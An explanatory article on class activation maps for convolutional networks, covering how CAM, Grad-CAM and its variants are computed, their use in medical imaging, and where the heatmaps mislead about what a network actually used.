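# Class activation maps: what they explain about convolutional networks, and where they mislead on inputs people cannot read

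## Convolutional networks, heatmaps and the question they are meant to answer

A class activation map is a heatmap showing which parts of an input supported a convolutional neural network's score for one class. If a network labels a photograph "dog", the map for "dog" might be bright over the animal's head and dark over the lawn. The original method, CAM, dates from 2015. Grad-CAM, a generalization that works with almost any convolutional network, has since become the usual choice. People use the maps to find out whether a network relies on the evidence they expected or on a coincidental pattern in the data.

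The maps are especially common in medical imaging. Bhati, Nahata and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, found CAM, Grad-CAM or a variant in 21 of 32 studies published between 2018 and May 2026. Only four of the 32 measured the quality of the explanation itself. Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, list Grad-CAM in 36 of 61 studies. Both reviews included only studies that explain their networks, and many studies do not. In *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*, 47 of 127 studies used any explanation method, 31 of them Grad-CAM. In *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, 40 of 213 used any method. Grad-CAM has also spread to vision transformers, a newer kind of network that cuts an image into patches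 and has no convolutional feature maps. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, identified 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to these networks, most of which do not fully explain how they adapted it.

### One image through a convolutional network

A grey image is a grid of numbers, one per pixel. Take an image of five by five pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white, that shows a short white bar on a black ground:

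```
0  1  0  0  0
0  1  0  0  0
0  1  0  0  0
0  0  0  0  0
0  0  0  0  0
```

The network has to decide between two classes, "vertical bar" and "horizontal bar". Its basic operation is convolution. A filter (or kernel), here a grid of two by two weights, slides over the image, and at each position the network multiplies every weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the four products. Let the filter have −1 in both cells of its left column and +1 in both cells of its right column. The result is then positive wherever the image goes from dark to bright, reading left to right, negative where it goes from bright to dark, and zero on a flat patch. The grid of results is a feature map:

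```
2  -2  0  0
2  -2  0  0
1  -1  0  0
0   0  0  0
```

The output measures four by four because a filter two pixels wide fits into a five-pixel row at four positions. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) gives the general rule that a filter of width k, moving one step at a time over an input of width i, yields an output of width i − k + 1. The filter uses the same four weights at all sixteen positions, whereas a layer with a separate weight between every pixel and every output would need 400. In a real network, training sets the weights by adjusting them over many labelled examples until the network's answers match the labels.

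The next step, ReLU (rectified linear unit), replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so the −2, −2 and −1 in the column become zeros. Pooling then shrinks the map. Max pooling, the most common kind, divides the map into two-by-two blocks and keeps the largest number in each. This reduces the sixteen values to four, with 2 and 0 in the top row and 1 and 0 in the bottom row.

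Each of these four numbers depends on a limited patch of the image, its receptive field. The 2 at the top left comes from four positions of the filter, which together cover the nine pixels in the upper left corner of the image. A heatmap on the pooled grid can therefore single out a patch but not a pixel. Deeper networks repeat the procedure, sliding filters over the feature maps of the previous layer. With each repetition, the receptive fields grow and the grid gets coarser. Bhati and colleagues work out the effect for a medical scan of 128 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a side. After four rounds of pooling, the grid has eight cells a side. Each cell stands for a block of 4,096 voxels, about 4 cubic centimetres at a resolution of one millimetre, which is large enough for a small lesion to disappear in.

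At the end, the network computes a class score, or logit, for each class. Suppose it has a second filter, a copy of the first rotated by 90 degrees, which responds where the image goes from dark above to bright below. On this image, ReLU leaves only zeros in the second filter's feature map. Suppose also that the score for "vertical bar" is the sum of the first filter's pooled values, and the score for "horizontal bar" is the sum of the second's. The scores are then 3 and 0, which softmax converts into probabilities of about 95 and 5 percent.

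### The gradient of a score, and the saliency map

One way to measure how much a pixel matters to that score of 3 is to change the pixel slightly. Brightening the middle pixel of the bar from 1 to 1.1 raises the score for "vertical bar" to 3.1. The score changes by as much as the pixel does, so the slope is 1. Brightening the black pixel to its left from 0 to 0.1 lowers the score to 2.9, a slope of −1. Brightening the black pixel to its right leaves the score at 3, because the filter's results there are negative and ReLU removes them. These slopes, one per pixel, make up the gradient of the class score with respect to the input, or input gradient. A single backward pass through the network computes all of them.

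The black pixel on the left has as steep a slope as the white one beside it, although its value is 0 and it adds nothing to any of the filter's sums. The gradient measures how much the score would change if a pixel changed, not how much the pixel contributed to the present score. The two are easy to confuse when reading a heatmap.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, displayed the input gradient as a map of pixel importance. They started with a score that is a weighted sum of the pixels, where the size of a pixel's weight is a fair measure of its importance. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum, but a weighted sum approximates it near a given image, and the weights of that approximation are the gradient. The map shows the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel, or the largest absolute value across the channels for a colour image.

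The term "saliency map" now covers any heatmap that assigns an importance value to each part of an input. A class activation map is a saliency map built from the feature maps of a convolutional layer, usually a late one, rather than from the pixels.

Simonyan and colleagues wanted their maps to locate objects. They expected the steepest slopes to lie on the object, used colour-based segmentation to extend the marked pixels to the whole object, and drew a box around the result. They entered these boxes in the 2013 ImageNet localization contest, where their error was 46.4 percent, against 29.9 percent for the winner. This was a respectable result for a network trained on class labels alone, without any boxes, and it helps to explain why people came to read saliency maps as pointers to objects.

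### Where, what and why

A user may have three different questions about such a map: where in the input the evidence lay, what the evidence was (such as a colour, shape or texture), and why it counted for this class and not another.

For the toy network, all three questions have answers. The evidence was in the left part of the image, mostly towards the top. It was a step from dark to bright, and it counted for "vertical bar" because the last layer adds that filter's values to the score for "vertical bar" and to no other. Nobody can read a real network this way. The one that Simonyan and colleagues used had five convolutional layers, four of them with 256 filters each, and 1,000 classes. A heatmap of its input shows where the evidence is, but not what it consists of or why it counts for a class.

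Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, give an example with faces. A network put three people into the age groups 3–7, 25–32 and over 60, and in all three cases the heatmap marked the region of the eyes. The researchers then traced each score back through individual feature maps and collected sample images to which those feature maps mattered most. The child's score depended on large irises and round eyes, the young adult's on the visible white of the eye and the eyebrows, and the older person's largely on wrinkles and tear sacs. The heatmaps did not distinguish these three kinds of evidence. *CRAFT* (2022) and *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) make the same criticism of heatmaps in general.

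Users also often leave part of the why question unsaid. "Why husky?" may mean "why husky and not shih-tzu?", or only "why a dog?". Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, point out that fur texture may separate a husky from a shih-tzu yet be irrelevant to whether the animal is a dog or a cat, so the same map can answer one of these questions well and another badly. In their view, the field has never agreed on what saliency maps are for. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, printed two saliency maps for a single photograph of a dog, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps looked essentially alike, so a user could not learn from them why the network preferred the husky.

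### Faithful maps and plausible maps

A map can also be wrong about which places the network used, even when it looks right. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. The paper is about language software, but the terms also apply to images. For saliency maps, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) offers a more exact standard, which is that the map should mark every region that substantially influences the output and no other region. The second requirement is location faithfulness, which a map has if it highlights only places that the network used for the score. Plausibility depends partly on the reader. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in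 Biomedicine* (2022) stresses that it varies with a person's prior knowledge and biases.

Suppose that in one hospital only the chest X-rays of pneumonia patients have a small metal marker in the corner, and a network has learned to identify pneumonia by the marker alone. A map that highlights the marker is faithful to what the network does, though a doctor would find it absurd. It is also useful, because it shows that nobody should rely on the network. A map that highlights the lung is plausible but false, and would make people more likely to use the network.

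Localization and faithfulness can also diverge on real data. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) used 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients with three types of tumour. They compared an ordinary network with one whose training also rewarded Grad-CAM maps that stayed consistent when the image was flipped or cropped. The extra reward moved the heat towards the tumour, raising the share of images in which the map's peak fell inside the radiologists' outline from 27 to 36 percent, and the share of all heat inside the outline from 11 to 18 percent. Faithfulness did not consistently improve. It was tested with three measures of how the output changes when the highlighted parts are removed or restored, of which one improved, one got worse and one did not change.

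This is a single experiment with one dataset, one type of network and one random seed, so it cannot show how often the two properties diverge. It does show that a better match with an expert's outline does not guarantee a more faithful map. Both networks classified more than 94 percent of the pituitary tumour images correctly, yet the peak of the map lay inside the tumour in fewer than 13 percent of them. These maps may still be accurate, even though a radiologist would call them poor, because earlier work on the same dataset found that the type of tumour can be predicted from parts of the image outside the tumour. Akter and colleagues leave open whether their networks relied on those parts.

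Inspecting the map more closely will not settle such a case. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They also doubt that any method will be perfectly faithful, and would prefer to ask how faithful a map is, for which model and on which inputs. That seems the sensible question to ask of class activation maps too, and answering it requires tests on the network.

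### When the input is a table

With a photograph or a scan, a reader can at least see what lies under the hot spot. Not every input to a convolutional network allows that. One that does not is the connectivity matrix, a square table whose entry in row i and column j gives the strength of the connection between nodes i and j. In a brain connectivity matrix each node is a brain region and each edge is the connection between two regions. Researchers often measure the strength of an edge as a correlation, that is, by how closely the activity of the two regions rises and falls together during a scan. Here is a matrix for four regions, with invented values:

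| | Left visual | Right visual | Left motor | Right motor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left visual | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Right visual | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Left motor | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Right motor | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The diagonal holds only each region's correlation with itself, and every other value occurs twice, because the edge between left visual and right visual is the same in both directions. The sixteen entries therefore contain six edges. With 100 regions, there would be 10,000 entries and 4,950 edges.

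This table is a grid of numbers, like the image of the white bar, so the same filters can slide over it. A two-by-two filter in the upper right corner covers the four edges that join the visual regions to the motor regions. But convolution is designed for data in which the order along an axis matters, as Dumoulin and Visin put it, such as the rows and columns of a photograph. Whoever drew up the table chose the order of its regions.

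A class activation map of this input is a heatmap over the table. Suppose a network distinguishes patients from healthy people, and its map for "patient" is hot where the row "right visual" meets the column "left motor". The entry there is 0.1. Three other edges in the table have values of 0.1 or 0.2, and a reader would see nothing about this one that suggests a patient or a mistake.

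## How class activation maps are computed

Every class activation map is a weighted sum of feature maps, and the methods differ mainly in where the weights come from. CAM uses weights taken directly from the network. It is the best method to start with because its map is an exact breakdown of the class score.

### CAM: the class score spread over a grid

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, devised CAM for networks that apply global average pooling after the last convolutional layer, which replaces each feature map with the average of its values. These networks then compute the score for each class as a weighted sum of the averages. Each class has its own weight for each feature map, learned in training. Most networks also add a constant, the bias, to each score, but Zhou and colleagues set it to zero because it had little or no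 effect on the classification.

Write F_k(i, j) for the value of feature map k in row i and column j, w_k for the weight that the class gives to this feature map, and Z for the number of cells in the grid. The class score is

```
score = Σ_k  w_k × [ (1/Z) × Σ_ij F_k(i, j) ]
```

This formula first averages each feature map over the grid and then adds up the feature maps. The order of addition does not matter, so one can also add up the feature maps in each cell first and average over the grid afterwards:

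```
score = (1/Z) × Σ_ij [ Σ_k  w_k × F_k(i, j) ]
```

The expression in brackets gives one number per cell, and these numbers are the class activation map. Their average is the class score, so their sum is the score times the constant Z. (Zhou and colleagues leave out the division by Z, and in their notation the entries add up to the score itself.)

Take a network with only two feature maps of two by two cells:

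```
feature map 1      feature map 2
3  1               0  0
0  0               2  2
```

Both have an average of 1. Let the class "cat" have the weights 2 and −1, which gives it a score of 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1. Its map is twice the first feature map minus the second:

```
 6   2
-2  -2
```

The entries sum to 4, and dividing by the four cells gives the score of 1. Now let the class "dog" have the weights −1 and 2. The feature maps are the same, but the map is different:

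```
-3  -1
 4   4
```

These entries also sum to 4, so "dog" has a score of 1 as well, and softmax gives each class 50 percent. The classes tie because the top row of the maps supports "cat" and counts against "dog", while the bottom row does the opposite. Zhou and colleagues found a similar split in a photograph of a domed building, where the map for "dome" covers the round upper part and the map for "palace" covers the flat part below it.

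This calculation is exact for the cells of the last feature maps, but not for the pixels in their receptive fields.

The zero point of the map is also less firm than it looks. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, point out that one can therefore add the same number to every class's weight for a feature map without changing any probability. Add 3 to both classes' weights for feature map 2, so that "cat" has 2 and 2 and "dog" has −1 and 5. Both scores rise from 1 to 4, the probabilities stay at 50 percent, and the map for "cat" becomes

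```
6  2
4  4
```

After the change, the bottom row counts for "cat" instead of against it, even though the network gives the same answers. The difference between the two maps does not change. "Cat" minus "dog" is still 9 and 3 in the top row and −6 and −6 in the bottom row. A class activation map is therefore more reliable for explaining "why cat and not dog?" than "why cat?". Oh and Noh propose training a second final layer that decides separately for each class whether it is present, and computing the map from that layer. With this layer, Grad-CAM located objects much better in VGG-16 and slightly worse in ResNet-50, two common networks.

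### Grad-CAM: weights from gradients

CAM needs one weight per feature map, and many networks have no such weights. VGG-16, for example, passes its last feature maps through several fully connected layers, in which every output has a separate weight for every input value. To use CAM on such networks, Zhou and colleagues had to replace these layers with global average pooling and train the networks further. The modified networks misclassified more images on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The error rate rose from 31.2 to 33.4 percent for VGG-16 and from 42.6 to 51.1 percent for the older AlexNet.

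Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need for surgery by estimating the weights from gradients:

1. Choose a class and a convolutional layer, usually the last one, and run the image through the network to obtain the feature maps and the class score.
2. Compute the derivative of the class score with respect to every value in every feature map. The backward pass can stop at the chosen layer.
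3. Average the derivatives over each feature map. The average is that feature map's weight.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add up the results and apply ReLU.

In symbols, with a_k for the weight of feature map k:

```
a_k       = (1/Z) × Σ_ij  ∂score / ∂F_k(i, j)
map(i, j) = ReLU( Σ_k  a_k × F_k(i, j) )
```

On a network with global average pooling, this procedure leads back to CAM. Raising a single value in feature map k by one unit raises the average of the map by 1/Z, and so raises the score by w_k/Z. This holds for every cell, so the average derivative is also w_k/Z. Grad-CAM's weights are CAM's weights divided by a constant. In the example, they are 0.5 and −0.25 for "cat", and before the ReLU the map is

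```
 1.5   0.5
-0.5  -0.5
```

which is a quarter of the CAM. The factor disappears when software rescales the map for display.

In a network with further layers after the feature maps, the derivative usually differs from cell to cell. Grad-CAM still uses a single average for each feature map, and the values in its heatmap may no longer add up to the score. HiResCAM, a later variant, keeps the separate derivatives because averaging can highlight places the network did not use.

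Grad-CAM works for any output that has a derivative. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to a network that answers questions about photographs. When asked for the colour of a fire hydrant, the network scored several answers, and Grad-CAM produced a separate map for each. The map for "red" highlighted the lower part of the hydrant, the map for "yellow" highlighted its cap, and the map for "yellow and red" highlighted all of it.

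### From the grid to the picture

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) note in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* that users nearly always see the grid only after software has enlarged it, rescaled it and laid it over the image in colour. Each of these steps loses information.

A class activation map depends on the layer it is computed from. Early layers respond to edges and textures on a fine grid, while late layers respond to object parts on a coarse one. Selvaraju and colleagues computed maps for "tiger cat" at different depths of VGG-16 and AlexNet and found that the highlighted regions matched the animal less and less well as they moved to earlier layers. The last convolutional layer is therefore the usual choice, although its maps lose detail that earlier layers still had. In a network with 200 layers, the maps of neighbouring layers were mostly similar but changed markedly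 where the network reduces the size of its grid.

ReLU removes the negative entries. The map for "cat" becomes

```
6  2
0  0
```

and the two entries of −2 are gone. They mattered to the result, since without the bottom row the score for "cat" would have been 2 instead of 1. After this step, a zero may mean that the network found nothing in that place, or that it found evidence against the class, or that evidence for and against cancelled out. The entries also no longer add up to the score, even in CAM's own architecture. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to see only what raises the score, and they expected negative cells to belong to other classes. They supported the choice with an object-finding test. Without ReLU, the share of images in which Grad-CAM failed to locate the object under the right class rose from 59.7 to 75.0 percent. A user who wants the hidden half can reverse the sign of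 the weights before applying ReLU. For "cat", this gives zeros in the top row and twos in the bottom row. Selvaraju and colleagues call such a map a counterfactual explanation, because removing what it marks would make the network more confident.

Rescaling brings the values into the range from 0 to 1. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, describe two ways of doing so. Max normalization sets negative values to zero and divides the rest by the largest value, which turns the map for "cat" into 1 and 0.33 over two zeros. Min-max normalization subtracts the smallest value and divides by the distance between smallest and largest. If the map still has its negative entries, this can be misleading. The map for "dog" becomes

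```
0  0.29
1  1
```

and the cell with −1, which counts against "dog", now looks like weak support. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) found a related problem in real maps. A few very low cells stretch the scale, the background moves up with everything else, and a threshold that separates object from background in one image fails in the next.

Either way, the scaling removes the map's original maximum. If "cat" had weights of 0.02 and −0.01, its score would be 0.01 instead of 1, but the picture would be the same. A bright red patch marks the strongest support within one map, however weak that support may be, so colours cannot be compared across images, classes or networks. In one test, Selvaraju and colleagues took a low maximum as a sign that a class was absent from the image, which is impossible once every map peaks at 1. Kim and colleagues tried to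 describe what a single value of a finished CAM means, and concluded that their best description would be hard to convey even to experts. They propose a different network, CALM, in which each value is the probability that the decisive cue was in that place and that the network recognized the class correctly. CALM requires its own training and classifies somewhat less accurately.

The last step is enlargement. The last feature maps of VGG-16 have 14 by 14 cells. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell stands for a block of 16 by 16 pixels. Software usually fills in the pixels by bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the nearest cells. Enlarging the rescaled map for "cat" from two by two to four by four gives

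```
1.00  0.83  0.50  0.33
0.75  0.63  0.38  0.25
0.25  0.21  0.13  0.08
0.00  0.00  0.00  0.00
```

The third row now has some heat, even though it lies in the lower half of the image, where the evidence counted against "cat". The smooth transitions come from the interpolation, not the network, and they hide how coarse the grid was. Selvaraju and colleagues suspected that the coarse grid was why their maps missed the thin frames of bicycles. To bring back fine detail, they multiplied the enlarged map by a pixel-level saliency map. This combination, Guided Grad-CAM, looks much sharper, but it later failed a test in which researchers randomized the network's weights.

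All these choices can change the map while the network stays the same. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 papers on these methods, recommends that future papers state at least the layer, the normalization, the threshold and the output that the map explains.

### Variants that weight the feature maps differently

Most of the later methods keep the weighted sum and change the rule for the weights. For the network with two feature maps, the rules give these results:

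| Method | Weight of a feature map | Weights for "cat" | Weights for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | The class's own weight in the last layer | 2, −1 | −1, 2 |
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 0.5, −0.25 | −0.25, 0.5 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Weighted sum of the positive gradients | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5 |
| Score-CAM | Score of the image when the feature map masks it | Depend on the image | Depend on the image |
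| Ablation-CAM | Relative fall in the score when the feature map is set to zero | 2, −1 | −1, 2 |
| Eigen-CAM | Share in the strongest common pattern, for any class | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) was designed to keep small objects from fading in the picture. In the paper's example, three feature maps of 80 cells each respond to an object in 15, 4 and 2 cells. The gradient is 1 in those cells and 0 elsewhere, so Grad-CAM's weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the feature map with the largest patch dominates the picture. Grad-CAM++ ignores negative gradients and gives each remaining gradient its own coefficient, which in this example makes the three weights equal.

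In practice, the coefficients barely affect the heatmap. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, computed them for 10,000 ImageNet-style photographs and found that nearly all were close to one half. Rescaling removes this common factor, so the heatmaps are almost the same as those of Grad-CAM with the negative gradients left out. Lerma and Lucas also found errors in the derivation of the coefficients and a few extreme values, including one below minus one million. The main practical difference from Grad-CAM is that Grad-CAM++ omits negative gradients, which can hide evidence against a class. In the example, feature map 2 drops out of the map for "cat" altogether. If a cell holds evidence both for and against a class, Grad-CAM++ can show the support at full strength.

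Score-CAM uses no gradients. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, object that a gradient shows only the effect of a tiny change. In one of their examples, the feature map with the largest Grad-CAM weight raised the score least when they ran the network on only the part of the image that the map marked. Score-CAM bases its weights on this kind of test. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, rescales it to the range from 0 to 1, multiplies the image by it and runs the network on the result. Feature maps that leave a high score receive large weights. A softmax then makes all weights positive and makes them sum to 1, so no feature map can count against the class. Since the feature maps usually contain no negative values, the final ReLU then changes nothing, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues note.

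Ablation-CAM instead sets one feature map at a time to zero and measures how far the score falls, as a fraction of the original score. Without feature map 1, the score for "cat" falls from 1 to −1, a drop of 2. Without feature map 2, it rises from 1 to 2, or a drop of −1. These weights match CAM's only because both feature maps average 1 and the original score is 1. In general, a feature map with a higher average gets a larger weight. Both methods are slow. According to *Cluster-CAM* (2023), they need hundreds or even thousands of runs of the network to produce one class activation map, whereas Grad-CAM needs one run forward and one backward.

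Eigen-CAM (Bany Muhammad and Yeasin, 2020) differs most from the other methods because it does not use the class. It takes the first principal component of the feature maps, which is the single pattern that accounts for more of their activity than any other. In the example, feature map 1 is slightly more active than feature map 2 (its squared values add up to 10, against 8), so the Eigen-CAM map is hot in the top row for both "cat" and "dog". For "dog", the top row is where the evidence against the class lies. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin present independence from the class as an advantage because the map stays usable when the last layers of the network make a mistake, but it is a drawback for anyone who wants to know how the mistake came about.

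In their review, Eshghi and colleagues conclude that the variants explain different things and are not interchangeable. Grad-CAM shows which feature maps support a score under small changes. Score-CAM shows which parts of the image preserve the score when the rest is dimmed. Finer-CAM, a more recent method, shows what separates two similar classes by explaining the difference between their scores. FAM explains an image's internal representation and does not require a class. The review found no method that is faithful, shows fine detail, takes little computation and works on every network, and newer methods were not consistently better than older ones. Two maps of the same image can therefore disagree without either being wrong.

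### Finding objects in ImageNet

The early papers tested their maps largely by how well they located objects. They used the ImageNet localization task, which Simonyan and colleagues had entered with their input gradients. The task is to name the object in a photograph and draw a box around it. Under the scoring rule given in *Region-CAM* (2025), an answer is correct if the class is right and the area shared by the drawn box and the true box is at least half of the total area they cover together. Top-1 error allows one guess at the class, and top-5 error allows five.

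Zhou and colleagues kept the cells above 20 percent of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected patch. With a modified GoogLeNet trained on class labels without any boxes, they reached a top-5 localization error of 42.9 percent on the test images, 3.5 points below that of Simonyan and colleagues. A more elaborate rule, which proposed tight and loose boxes for the most likely classes, reduced the error to 37.1 percent. AlexNet trained with boxes had an error only 2.9 points lower, at 34.2 percent, partly because it was a weaker network than GoogLeNet. GoogLeNet trained with boxes had an error of 26.7 percent.

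Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on VGG-16 with a threshold of 15 percent. Its localization error was 56.5 percent for top-1 and 46.4 percent for top-5, compared with 57.2 and 45.1 percent for CAM on a retrained VGG-16. Neither method was clearly better at finding objects, but Grad-CAM had the advantage of not changing the network or its accuracy.

Many later methods reported large improvements on CAM. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020) called these gains illusory, because researchers had chosen thresholds and other settings using images with bounding boxes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, reprints a comparison of six methods under equal conditions on three image datasets. CAM had the highest average, 61.2 points, while the five newer methods averaged between 59.2 and 60.9. Recent figures for CAM remain modest, with Oh and Noh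 measuring a top-1 error of 52.3 percent for plain CAM on ResNet-50 in 2025.

### Why finding an object does not explain a decision

A map can score well on localization without any connection to the network's decision. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020) includes a baseline that places the same blob in the centre of every image. It uses no network and still averages 50.5 points over three image collections, because photographers tend to put the object in the middle. Eigen-CAM, which ignores the class and so cannot tell the evidence for "cat" from the evidence for "dog", also located objects well. Its top-1 localization error on VGG-16 was 47.7 percent, compared with 56.5 percent for Grad-CAM, though the comparison favours Eigen-CAM because its boxes counted whether or not the network had named the right class.

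Localization and explanation also require different maps. Kim and colleagues point out that localization requires the full extent of the object, whereas an explanation should mark the cues that determined the classification, which may be small. If a network recognizes a hen by its head, an accurate map covers the head, and a box around the head fails the overlap rule. In CAM's own examples, the heat for "hen" does lie on the head. Chattopadhyay and colleagues criticize Grad-CAM because its heat often covers only part of an object. This is a weakness for localization, but it may be correct for an explanation.

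Tuning a method for localization can make it worse as an explanation. Selvaraju and colleagues tried a version of Grad-CAM that uses the absolute value of each gradient, so that evidence against a class counts as evidence for it. In the example, the weights for "cat" would become 0.5 and 0.25, and the map would show the bottom row as support for "cat". On ImageNet, this version had a slightly lower localization error than the standard one, 58.2 against 59.7 percent. Most ImageNet photographs show objects of a single class, so mixing up the evidence for different classes does little harm to localization.

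Comparing a map with a bounding box can also miss a difference that matters to the user. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses, using pictures from an image search in which 78 percent of the doctors were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women. The network was right on 82 percent of new images, and Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. After the researchers balanced the training pictures, accuracy rose to 90 percent, and in their examples the maps highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves instead. The maps highlighted part of the person in both cases, so both networks could have passed a test based only on whether the map locates the person.

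## Whether the highlighted places were used by the network

The maps of doctors and nurses were useful only because the researchers inferred, as nearly every user of a heatmap does, that the network used the places the map highlighted, in this case the face. If this inference is wrong, a developer may try to fix a nonexistent fault or miss a real one. The inference holds for maps with location faithfulness, which Grad-CAM maps don't always have.

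Grad-CAM's weak point is its averaging step, which gives each feature map a single weight and applies it to every cell. This assumes that the layers after the feature maps treat all positions alike. Global average pooling does, but a fully connected layer has a separate weight for every position, so the same activation can strongly affect the output in one corner of the image and have no effect in another.

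### One weight for a whole feature map

Take a network with a single feature map of two by two cells, followed by one fully connected layer:

```
feature map      output weights
2  0             3  0
0  4             0  0
```

The score is 2 × 3 + 4 × 0 = 6, and all of it comes from the top left. The 4 at the bottom right has a weight of zero, so changing it to 0 or 400 would leave the score at 6.

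The derivative of the score with respect to each cell is that cell's weight. Grad-CAM averages the four derivatives to 0.75 and multiplies the feature map by this number:

```
1.5  0
0    3
```

The map peaks at the bottom right, which contributed nothing to the score. After rescaling, the cell that produced the whole score appears at half strength. If the activation at the bottom right were 400, the cell that produced the score would be practically invisible.

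Draelos and Carin (2020) identified this failure in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. They point out that a single weight can only preserve a feature map's pattern or, if the weight is negative, invert it. It cannot strengthen one cell and weaken another. This leads to further errors. If the weight at the bottom right is −1 instead of 0, that cell lowers the score from 6 to 2. The average derivative is now 0.5, and the Grad-CAM map has a 1 at the top left and a 2 at the bottom right, so evidence against the class appears as the strongest support for it. If the bottom-right weight is −3, the average is zero and the map is blank, although both cells affected the score.

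Real networks add up hundreds of feature maps, and errors in some may offset errors in others. The example therefore shows what can go wrong but not how large the error usually is.

### HiResCAM and its guarantee

Draelos and Carin's own method, HiResCAM, leaves out the averaging. It multiplies every value in a feature map by its own derivative and then adds up the feature maps:

```
map(i, j) = Σ_k  ∂score / ∂F_k(i, j) × F_k(i, j)
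```

For display, ReLU and rescaling follow, as in Grad-CAM. In the example, the map is

```
6  0
0  0
```

which puts the whole score where it came from. In the version with a weight of −1, the bottom right gets −4 before the ReLU, and the entries add up to the score of 2.

This works because of the way a fully connected layer computes a score. If w_k(i, j) is the weight that the class gives to one cell of feature map k, then

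```
score = Σ_k Σ_ij  w_k(i, j) × F_k(i, j) + bias
```

The derivative of the score with respect to F_k(i, j) is w_k(i, j), so the products in the HiResCAM map are the terms that the network adds up to get the score. The map leaves out only the bias, which isn't tied to any location in the image. HiResCAM therefore gives an exact breakdown of the score, as CAM does for networks with global average pooling.

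The guarantee requires that the map come from the last convolutional layer and that only one fully connected layer follow it. *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (Draelos and Carin, 2021) extends the proof to a network that scores each slice of a scan with the same fully connected layer and then averages the scores. The proof still holds because averaging only divides every term by the number of slices.

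With several fully connected layers, the terms no longer separate in this way. Suppose the later layers cap a cell's contribution to the score, so that the score rises with the cell's activation up to 1 and then stays flat. At an activation of 4, the derivative is zero, so HiResCAM leaves the cell dark even though removing the activation would lower the score from 1 to 0.

| After the last convolutional layer | Grad-CAM at that layer | HiResCAM at that layer |
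|---|---|---|
| Global average pooling and one linear layer | Exact for each cell, up to a constant factor | Same map as Grad-CAM |
| One fully connected layer, no pooling | Can highlight unused cells | Exact for each cell |
| Several fully connected layers | No guarantee | No guarantee |

"Exact" refers to the map before the ReLU. If a user picks an earlier convolutional layer, neither method guarantees that the network used the highlighted places. In 2020, Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient-based method that guaranteed this for every network, and they recommended choosing a network to suit the method for sensitive applications.

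They measured the gap on photographs of 20 kinds of object, using variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that end in one fully connected layer without global average pooling. For these networks, the true contribution of each cell is known. Grad-CAM's map differed from the true contributions for every class. In the ResNet variant, the mean distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes. HiResCAM's distance was zero by construction, because the products it computes were used as the true contributions.

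People preferred the less accurate Grad-CAM maps in some respects. Draelos and Carin showed online workers 250 pairs of maps, one from each method, without naming the methods. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM also matched the outlines of the objects slightly better. In the ResNet variant, its average overlap was 31.8 percent, compared with 29.1 percent for the other method. Grad-CAM's averaging tends to spread the highlighting over more of the object, which makes the map look more plausible but less faithful to what the network used.

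In medicine, such an error can discredit a network that works as intended. Draelos and Carin show chest scans in which a network had found two lung abnormalities. The HiResCAM maps highlighted the lungs, while the Grad-CAM maps for the same network and scans highlighted the body wall and the heart. A radiologist who had only the Grad-CAM maps would conclude that the network had relied on the wrong part of the body.

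### A network blind to part of the image

The comparisons above use the cells of the last feature maps as the ground truth. Taimeskhanov and colleagues used the pixels instead. They cut some of a network's connections so that part of the image could not affect the output, then checked whether the maps still highlighted that part.

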